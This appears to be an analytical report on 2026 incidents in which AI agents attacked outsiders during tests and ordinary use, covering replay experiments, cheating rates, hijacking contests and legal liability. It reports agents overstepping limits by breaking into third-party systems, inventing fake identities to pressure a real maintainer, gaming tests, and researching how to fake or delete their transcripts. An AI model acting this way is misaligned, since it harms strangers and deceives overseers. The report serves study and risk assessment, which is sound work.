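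Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published, that share had fallen almost to zero. Järviniemi and colleagues saw the same drift in replays of the AISI case. The longer Mythos 5 pursued the maintainer, the more often it described the maintainer as simulated. They had another model assess what Mythos 5 had observed, and it found that in 18 of 25 replays the evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise.

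If the false belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Anthropic tried this by replaying the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then said that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before. It changed course only when Anthropic inserted a line saying that the server was a live host on the public internet. Mythos 5 then always abandoned the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

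A false belief explains quite well what Opus 4.7 did, provided the belief is about permission. It is a poor explanation for Mythos 5, because that model's stated beliefs could change a great deal without changing its behaviour.

### Why the wording of a boundary matters

Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the test's isolation from the internet fails, the second statement becomes false, and an agent that finds a working website has to reconcile the two. It may decide that the prompt is wrong, or that the website is fake and breaking into it would harm nobody. A working connection does not contradict the recommended wording, which only forbids the agent to use it.

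Anthropic also wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. In July it thought a clear statement of these would probably have kept its models off the internet altogether. That was probably too optimistic, but it clearly did not help to leave the scope unstated.

Naming what the agent may touch and ruling out everything else is safer than listing forbidden targets, because no operator can list every stranger in the world. AISI's exercise had a list of forbidden targets, which covered parts of its own test network. In a few answers, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer's absence from that list as evidence that the maintainer was simulated.

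Better wording would have helped less in the AISI case. AISI never told the agents in its standing instructions that they had no internet access, yet Mythos 5 still concluded that a project's maintainer, a real person, was simulated. The reason it cited most often was that the project contained a settings file for Anthropic's coding assistant, which is weak evidence because many human programmers use the assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 invalid reasons of this kind across the models they tested. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack could therefore continue.

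### Do instructions stop an attack?

Two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether instructions stop these attacks. For one of them, OpenAI built an evaluation after the Hugging Face incident to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its scope while it works on ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI replaced the short, generic prompts it gives to research models with the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

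A hundredfold reduction is very large, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says that the rate "can" fall this far, so 100 may be closer to the best case than the average. It doesn't report absolute rates or the number of runs. It also changed the software and the instructions together, so we can't tell how much the instructions contributed. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave many attacks when an organisation runs many agents. If one agent in ten had attacked before, one in a thousand would attack afterwards, which would still be tens of agents among the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

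Järviniemi and colleagues tested more directly whether words could stop an attack. Their method relies on compaction. When a long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, the harness has the model write a summary of its work and continue from that. The researchers cut off the original AISI transcript just as Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and generated a summary at that point. They replaced wording that misleadingly called real people "personas" and added up to 16 clarifications. These included statements that the agent was on the live public internet, that the maintainers were real people outside the authorised targets, that an attack would have real consequences, and even that it would not help the agent reach the hidden data.

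Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet connection answered its commands. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. The attack rate did not fall as clarifications were added, and with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. A replay counted as continuing the attack if Mythos 5 prepared, attempted or completed a further harmful step.

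The model had understood the clarifications. When the researchers questioned it directly at the same point, it took about four clarifications, on average, before the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The same gap between answers and behaviour appeared in six of the seven models in this comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models, all of them Claude models.

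Anthropic analysed the same incident separately and published its assessment on the same day in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes the company as calling the model's treatment of the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty". Inventing people to put pressure on a stranger is deception whatever the model believed about the stranger. Anthropic had judged the earlier incidents less harshly, and had found no sign in Mythos 5's reasoning that it was aware of misleading anyone.

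In a final variation, the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the end of the summary, ordering the model to leave the maintainers alone and reverse anything it had already done to them. Mythos 5 continued attacking in 3 of 25 replays. The order stopped it in the other 22, whereas 16 earlier statements of fact had stopped it in none. Järviniemi and colleagues find the 3 failures concerning, with good reason, because a prohibition that fails 12% of the time is a poor safeguard. With only 25 replays, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 30%.

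Anthropic saw a similar pattern in the incident with the malicious package. Its researchers inserted a user message telling the agent to deal only with hosts, services and accounts named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it read before acting, 55% of the time when it had taken one turn since the message, and 40% of the time after three turns. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction it has already read.

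| Test | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Production harness and system prompt from the start | Compromise of outside systems down by more than 100 times |
| Anthropic, package incident | Stronger signs that the internet was real | No clear change in behaviour |
| Anthropic, package incident | Reminder of scope, immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
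| Anthropic, package incident | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, AISI incident | 16 clarifications in the summary | Continued in 25 of 25 replays |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, AISI incident | The same, plus a "DO NOT ATTACK" section | Continued in 3 of 25 replays |

Differences in setup could explain why the results seem to conflict. OpenAI's instructions were in place before the agent had done anything wrong, whereas AISI's clarifications reached a model that was already halfway through an attack. The AISI summary also still listed the attack among its next steps, alongside the objections to it. The models differed too, and Mythos 5 performed worst in almost every comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues themselves point out that operators usually put scope instructions in the system prompt or the user's message, and seldom in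 a summary.

This suggests that operators should state boundaries as orders at the start and repeat them during long runs. Compaction needs particular care because it can preserve a model's mistakes. In the AISI case, the harness's original summaries described real people as simulated, and the model then worked from those summaries. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the scope statement outside the summary and supplying it again after each compaction, but should still expect some agents to ignore it. Even when models in the AISI replays gave up, they typically did not undo what they had already done to the maintainer.

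### Whether newer models are safer

If instructions are only partly reliable, an operator might hope to choose a model that doesn't attack third parties even without them. AISI tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an authorised target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were much lower for Claude Opus 4.8 (8%), GPT-5.6 Sol (7%), Claude Opus 5 (1%) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (0.3%). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

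The two zeros may understate the risk. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking and seldom mentioned harm or scope, so it might attack where attacking is easier. The later, more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did attack. Opus 5.5 and the other recent Claude models often suspected that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

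AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much weight to give this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as one between improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, at least with biased reasoning. When it added more training environments designed to teach good conduct, the reasoning became less biased on a test it had kept separate. But AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. The newer models also did worse in Anthropic's own replication of the package incident than in AISI's test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%.

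In Anthropic's replication, the newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it received were fabricated, which was also true. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count the behaviour as evidence of misalignment whatever the model says about its surroundings, although one could argue that a model has done nothing wrong if it is right that they are simulated. They point out that Mythos 5 said the same about a real maintainer, and that OpenAI has found models voicing the suspicion in 0.76% of its internal, real-world traffic. Their advice seems right for anyone assessing risk to third parties, because an agent can harm real people while sincerely believing they don't exist.

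### Operational failure or alignment failure?

The operators have also argued about whether these were operational failures, in which people connected a capable attacker to the internet and did not watch it, or alignment failures, in which the models behaved in ways their developers had tried to train out of them.

Between July and August, Anthropic shifted from explaining its incidents as an operational failure towards explaining them as an alignment problem. On 30 July it considered them closer to an operational failure, and described the models' belief that they were in a simulation as "arguably reasonable". On 31 August it attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. It still held that its false statement about internet access and the clash of names had contributed, and that its models had no need to break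 out of anything. By September it was calling the conduct of Mythos 5 misaligned, and it conceded that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

OpenAI accepts the word "misaligned" but calls the Hugging Face case "an outlier scenario", produced by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may well have been rare, but the individual factors were not, according to OpenAI's own evidence. In May, an agent had attacked the package service over a spreadsheet, without a message board where other agents could encourage it, and out-of-bounds probing had been increasing during training.

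Outside commentators have mostly blamed the operators. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off, which treats the institute as the attacker rather than the model. Ciaran Martin, founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents involved different failures but had one in common: "they weren't being monitored". In the same article, Hobbhahn defended AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", though he too thought it should have had purpose-built monitoring.

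The experiments suggest that models' dispositions and operational failures both contribute to attacks. In AISI's simulated challenges, attack rates ranged from zero to 60% across models in the same environment. Operational failures alone would not produce such a spread, even allowing for models that recognised a test. But OpenAI's rate fell a hundredfold when the same task was run in a production setup instead of a bare research one, which is hard to explain if dispositions alone determine whether models attack.

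Whether people call an incident an operational failure or an alignment failure still affects what they do next. An operator that sees only an operational failure may fix one misconfigured connection and assume the agent will behave when something else goes wrong, while one that sees only an alignment failure may wait for a better model. Anthropic now guards against both mistakes by asking its testing partners for isolation and live monitoring as well as clear instructions.

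## Does the risk reach ordinary organisations, or only laboratories running hacking tests?

A company whose agents answer customers or tidy up spreadsheets has good reasons to think that the July attacks are the laboratories' problem.

### Why it might be only a laboratory problem

In the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases, the operator had told the agent to break into something. An agent that attacks the wrong target during a hacking test is still doing roughly what its operator asked. By contrast, a company that asks an agent to match invoices to payments has given it no reason to attack anybody.

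The laboratories had also removed protections that ordinary customers get. Anthropic wrote in July that the safeguards on its generally available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified", but it gave no test results. AISI points out that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested, and it saw "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". It advises businesses to defend themselves by getting the security basics right and checking code from outsiders, and does not suggest that they worry about their own agents. Commercial products also come with production prompts and software, which cut attacks more than a hundredfold in OpenAI's preliminary experiments.

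Stories about agents getting out of control also deserve some suspicion. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* argues that people are overhyping agents, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where humans clearly produced much of the impressive activity.

The weakest part of the sceptic's case is the argument that, with huge numbers of agents now at work, victims would have complained if agents often broke into systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

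### Attacks during ordinary research tasks

Agents have attacked outsiders while doing work unrelated to hacking. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of a service that scans web addresses for threats. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access. On three occasions in May and June 2026, agents that had failed to get data by normal means tried to exploit security flaws in the website that held it. They targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

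The agents made only a few attempts on each site, and the researchers saw no sign that any succeeded, although the records are incomplete. OpenAI had judged that its models' activity at the Australian institute "seemed consistent with public access". Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI was judging what its models obtained, since failed attempts would have obtained nothing. An operator that looks only for successful break-ins will miss attempts like these.

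Cable and colleagues link the Australian and Data USA attempts to agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own. OpenAI was training and evaluating its models at the time, so the Australian case is still a laboratory case. It shows that agents can attack outsiders even when they aren't in a hacking test, but it doesn't show that a released product would do the same.

There is some reason to think released models could also work around access limits. The researchers found agents doing this as early as 6 March, when one tried increasingly elaborate ways to fetch Thai drug-enforcement statistics. They think agents may have learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, though they say the evidence doesn't prove it. If they are right, a released model could keep the behaviour, and its customers would depend on later training and safeguards to suppress it.

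### An attack by an agent in ordinary use

The clearest case outside a laboratory involved no hacking. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him by name. Willison notes that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to its post.

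The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had set it up as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had told it to blog about its work. The operator says that nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh and that nobody read the post before it was published. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent ran in a sandbox with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh.

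A text file defined the agent's personality, with instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but also not to be "an asshole". Shambaugh found no sign in the file of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single developer could see everything the agent was doing.

Nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. If the operator directed the attack, it was misuse rather than overstepping, but the harm to Shambaugh was the same. He estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

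This is one case, and the damage was to a reputation. Still, it weakens two of the sceptic's arguments. Cyber safeguards would probably not have helped, because a filter that detects hacking isn't designed to block an angry blog post. The case also resembles AISI's more than AISI's statement about activity outside testing would suggest, because in both an agent pressured an open-source maintainer who was blocking its code.

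Smaller transgressions by agents in ordinary use seem common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving from users' public posts. It classes 237 as unauthorised access, 73 as unauthorised communication and 49 as misuse of credentials, with some reports in more than one class. The reports are unverified, and a language model sorted them into classes that don't separate harm to strangers from harm to the user's own files. Nobody knows how many runs went well. The collection is decent evidence that agents in everyday use exceed their permissions, but we can't infer much from it about how often this harms outsiders.

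### Hijacked agents and missing filters

An agent that never oversteps on its own can still attack a third party if an outsider hijacks it. The security company Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with AISI in which participants tried to make agents carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. They succeeded in about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) across 22 models.

Models have improved since then, but unevenly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt were independent, 1,000 attempts at 0.3% would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Gray Swan's contests collect both prompt injections and direct attempts to talk a model out of its rules, so the figures may cover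 misuse as well as hijacking. Because Gray Swan pays prizes, the figures show that people can turn agents to harmful ends, but are weak evidence of how often criminals do.

The argument from deployed safeguards also holds only if the operator has them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it on their own machines. The operator then gets the model's safety training, but not any filters or monitoring on the developer's servers. Unless the operator adds its own, it has safety training and no filters, as Anthropic did in its incidents. An open-weight model may be less skilled than the ones Anthropic was testing, but those models got into real companies through weak passwords and other basic flaws.

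### How much the choice of model matters

Models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

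OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, nearly 80 times Astra's rate. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and adds that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Open-weight models may therefore combine weaker filtering with a greater tendency to cheat.

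An operator choosing a model should look at these figures, but a low cheating rate doesn't guarantee that an agent won't attack outsiders. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Opus 5.5 never attacked an outsider, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 32% of runs. A later version of GPT-6 Astra is now the model that cheats least. OpenAI may have fixed the problem between versions, or the two tests may measure different things.

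### What the base rates imply

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, about 1 in 23,500. Even at Anthropic's rate, an operator making 1,000 comparable runs a day would expect a break-in about every 23 days. At AISI's rate, the same operator would expect about 82 runs with unsanctioned actions every day.

The following table applies Anthropic's rate to operators of different sizes, on the assumption that runs are independent.

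| Comparable runs per day | Average time between break-ins | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 years | 14% |
| 100 | 235 days | 79% |
| 1,000 | 23.5 days | Over 99.9% |

"Comparable" is a strong assumption, because neither rate transfers directly to ordinary use. Most companies keep the safeguards on, give their agents tasks that take minutes instead of many hours, and don't tell them to hack, all of which should make attacks rarer. If the rate were a hundred times lower, the operator with 1,000 runs a day would go more than six years, on average, before a break-in.

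In other ways, Anthropic's count may understate the risk from agents at ordinary organisations. An office agent with a browser is online all the time, whereas many of Anthropic's runs may have had no working internet connection. The count also leaves out failed attempts and harms such as the attack on Shambaugh.

The rate also varies by model. In AISI's test it was 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the other five models, so the 8% average doesn't describe any of them well.

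Measured rates also depend on how thoroughly reviewers look for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on hacking tasks. Under ordinary prompts, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, or about 15% of all runs. Kouremetis contrasts this with an earlier NIST review that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Much of the cheating he found, such as searching the web for published answers, harms no outsider, and the two reviews may have covered different models. But a fiftyfold gap is a reason for caution about low published rates. AISI treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

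The table's assumption of independence is also doubtful for operators whose agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% went on to cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These agents were cheating on tests rather than attacking anyone, but the Hugging Face attack also spread among agents that shared a message board. So an operator of connected agents could go for years without an incident and then have hundreds of attacking agents in a week.

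A company can't easily avoid these problems by measuring how often its own agents take unsanctioned actions. If it carefully reviews 1,000 runs and finds no such action, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 23,500, it would need about 70,000 runs without one. Small operators will never have that many runs, so they have to judge their exposure from what their agents can do.

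### Which operators are most exposed

An agent's tools matter most, because it can't attack outsiders it can't reach, however badly it behaves. Autonomy comes next, since it determines whether a person has a chance to intervene. The number of runs multiplies the remaining risk, while safeguards and a well-behaved model reduce it. Capability mainly affects how bad an attack would be. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

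By these measures, AI developers and organisations that run hacking tests with safeguards off should worry most. Security companies that use agents to test clients' defences should worry almost as much, because their agents have hacking tools and tasks that call for them, and a mistake about scope can lead an agent into a third party's network.

The next group is companies that run many unattended research or coding agents with open web access, a command line and stored passwords. These agents' tasks look much like those that led OpenAI's agents to probe data providers' websites. A company in this group has more reason to worry if it uses an open-weight model without filters or lets its agents share a workspace.

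Running only a few agents does not protect an organisation if those agents have enough freedom. MJ Rathbun was a single agent with a code-hosting account and a blog, and its operator mostly left it unsupervised.

### What a small firm can leave out

Suppose a ten-person accounting firm uses an agent to read incoming invoices and draft replies, and an employee checks and sends each reply. The agent has no browser or command line and can't send anything itself. When modelling threats, this firm can reasonably leave out escapes through undiscovered software flaws, secret cooperation between agents, simulated attack tests and live monitoring of the model's reasoning, and it doesn't need to estimate an attack rate.

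An organisation whose agent only drafts replies for an employee to check should still write down what the agent can reach, and remember that anyone who sends an invoice can try to hijack it. The employee's check covers much of that risk, provided the employee reads the drafts. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn partly from capability tests, found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. More capable agents may be harder to catch. In the Hugging Face case, METR found agents researching ways to fake or delete their own transcripts, but an agent that can only draft replies has little opportunity to do this.

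The firm should redo the assessment before letting the agent send replies without a check or giving it a browser to chase missing invoices on suppliers' websites. With those features on, the firm would be running an unattended agent that looks for data on other people's systems.

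## Who is answerable when an agent attacks an outsider?

Suppose the accounting firm gives its agent a browser, and the agent guesses a supplier's password to fetch a missing invoice. An employee who did this on purpose would probably have committed a crime. The agent can't commit a crime because it is not a legal person. Nobody at the firm meant to enter the supplier's system, so prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone there either. The supplier would have a better chance against the firm in a civil court, where carelessness can be enough to establish liability.

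### What computer-crime laws require

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, goes through its tests. One offence is to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information. In practice, almost any computer on the internet counts as protected. Another offence applies to a person who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage".

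The lawyers think the second offence could apply to an operator that disables a hacking model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. But the access must be intentional, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. OpenAI may have been reckless about whether its agents could get out, but it had tried to keep them in. AISI intended its agents to use the internet, but only to download tools.

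Cohen and colleagues cite two precedents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread without further direction from him and damaged university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system. Both cases help a prosecutor less than they seem to, because only the damage was unintended. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to enter its customers' cars. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, as of August 2026, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

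A court could get around the problem by treating the agent's knowledge as the operator's, much as companies already answer for what their employees know and do at work. METR found transcripts in which agents acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of scope, so the evidence of intent would then be strong. But this would extend the law considerably, because the rule for employees assumes that the employee is a person who can know things.

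The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 poses the same difficulty. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* points out that the Act's basic offence, in section 1, requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access. The person must also know that the access is unauthorised. Under section 3, which covers damage, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya thinks the law may not cover operators that negligently or recklessly release a system capable of real harm.

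This gap may not protect operators for long. If staff see their agent inside an outsider's system and let it continue, they know about the access from then on, and a prosecutor could argue that they intend it.

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells the US attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against people who use AI to break into computers. The order doesn't change what prosecutors must prove.

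Some defendants may argue that their agents had permission. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that on 5 August a US appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed in a CFAA claim against Perplexity, whose AI agents had covertly accessed private Amazon customer accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling offers little help to an operator whose agent accesses an account without anyone's permission.

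### Negligence and foreseeable harm

The CFAA also lets victims sue, but only over a violation of the Act, so they face the same problem of intent. A negligence claim doesn't require intent. The victim has to show that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and thereby caused them a loss.

American courts sometimes use a rule from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) to decide whether a defendant was negligent. Under the rule, a defendant who failed to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a company's agents have a 2% chance each year of causing an outsider a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. A court applying the rule would therefore fault the company for not spending $5,000 a year on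 a network block that would have prevented the loss.

The loss L includes losses to strangers. An assessment that counts only the operator's own losses treats everyone else's as zero, so it can't show that the operator weighed the risk that matters to the court.

Public incidents make it harder to argue that P was negligible. Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation in OpenAI's position to find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen the consequences. In OpenAI's defence, its spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI lab has identified misaligned behaviour as a challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This may be a fair complaint about being singled out, but it would also help a plaintiff show that the next attack was foreseeable.

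Whether an attack was foreseeable still depends on how the operator uses the agent. A security company that runs hacking agents can hardly claim that it could not foresee one attacking the wrong target. A company whose agent matches invoices, with the developer's safeguards on, could reasonably argue that a break-in was a remote possibility. That argument will weaken if more attacks by agents in ordinary use come to light.

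A written assessment can also hurt the operator, because a plaintiff may use it to show that the operator knew about a risk and did nothing. This is a reason to act on the assessment. Operators gain little by avoiding one, because negligence depends on what a reasonable operator would have known. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that reduce safety controls for a test to record their risk assessment, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It won't be if the containment didn't exist in practice, like the isolation that nobody checked in Anthropic's case.

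Victims face other obstacles. Courts in England and many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and a hacked company's loss may consist mainly of investigators' bills and staff time. A defendant can also blame the victim's weak passwords.

Courts may not need proof of what went wrong inside a model to find fault. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that courts can infer fault from the circumstances, as they might when an autonomous car runs a red light (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Lior thinks that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies deploying their models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

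### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. English courts applied this rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) to a landowner whose reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, they consider, among other things, whether reasonable care can remove the danger and whether the activity is common.

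Testing an unreleased model's hacking ability with its safeguards off resembles blasting in that few organisations do it and they know it is dangerous. But the American strict liability rule developed mainly for physical harm, and Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented its incidents. If so, reasonable care could have removed much of the danger, so negligence fits better. The comparison with blasting is even weaker for office agents, because so many businesses now use them.

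### Contracts between developer, operator and test partner

Contracts can settle how the companies involved share the cost of an attack, but they can't limit the claim of a victim who never signed one. Independent Tribune reports that one of Meta's models hacked another company during a security test, and that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which also supplied Anthropic's test environments. If the victim sued Meta, Meta could try to recover its costs from Irregular. One expert compared this to a customer suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer.

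A testing contract should state who checks that the environment is isolated, who watches the runs, who can stop them, and who pays if an outsider is harmed. The isolation check probably matters most, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the live internet connection, and agreeing on who pays would not have closed it.

An operator that rents a model usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, so it should check how they deal with harm to outsiders. It may also have claims against the developer beyond those terms. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* discusses claims that an agent's design was defective, which would depend partly on whether a safer design was feasible, and that the developer failed to warn of security risks.

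### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The word "used" means the bar applies to operators as well as developers. The plaintiff still has to prove its case, and the defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share the blame.

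A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its main claim is under a state hacking law that covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). "Causes" fits an operator better than "accesses", but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That allegation depends on what people at OpenAI knew before July. Agents had already misused exposed credentials in May.

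LASST, which was not hacked, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and is seeking an injunction. It argues that OpenAI's conduct diverted work and resources to dealing with the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face, the company that was hacked, reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*), but its chief executive has said he has no plans to sue.

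State attorneys general have been more active. In early August, a coalition of about 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records (Knowles, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*, 2026). The coalition also told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the attack until the company could show that it could run them responsibly. On 24 August, Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer-protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own subpoena about five weeks later.

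California went further on 16 November and sued OpenAI in the same San Francisco court. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, a claim states have long used against hazards such as pollution. The claim suits this case because the state doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) says Bonta counted the attack among 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", but press reports don't describe the others.

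Both are civil cases about an AI developer running its own tests. Even if California wins, the judgment may not settle much about the liability of a company that rents a model and uses it as the developer intended.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. In late November the bill was still in committee, although Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries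 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

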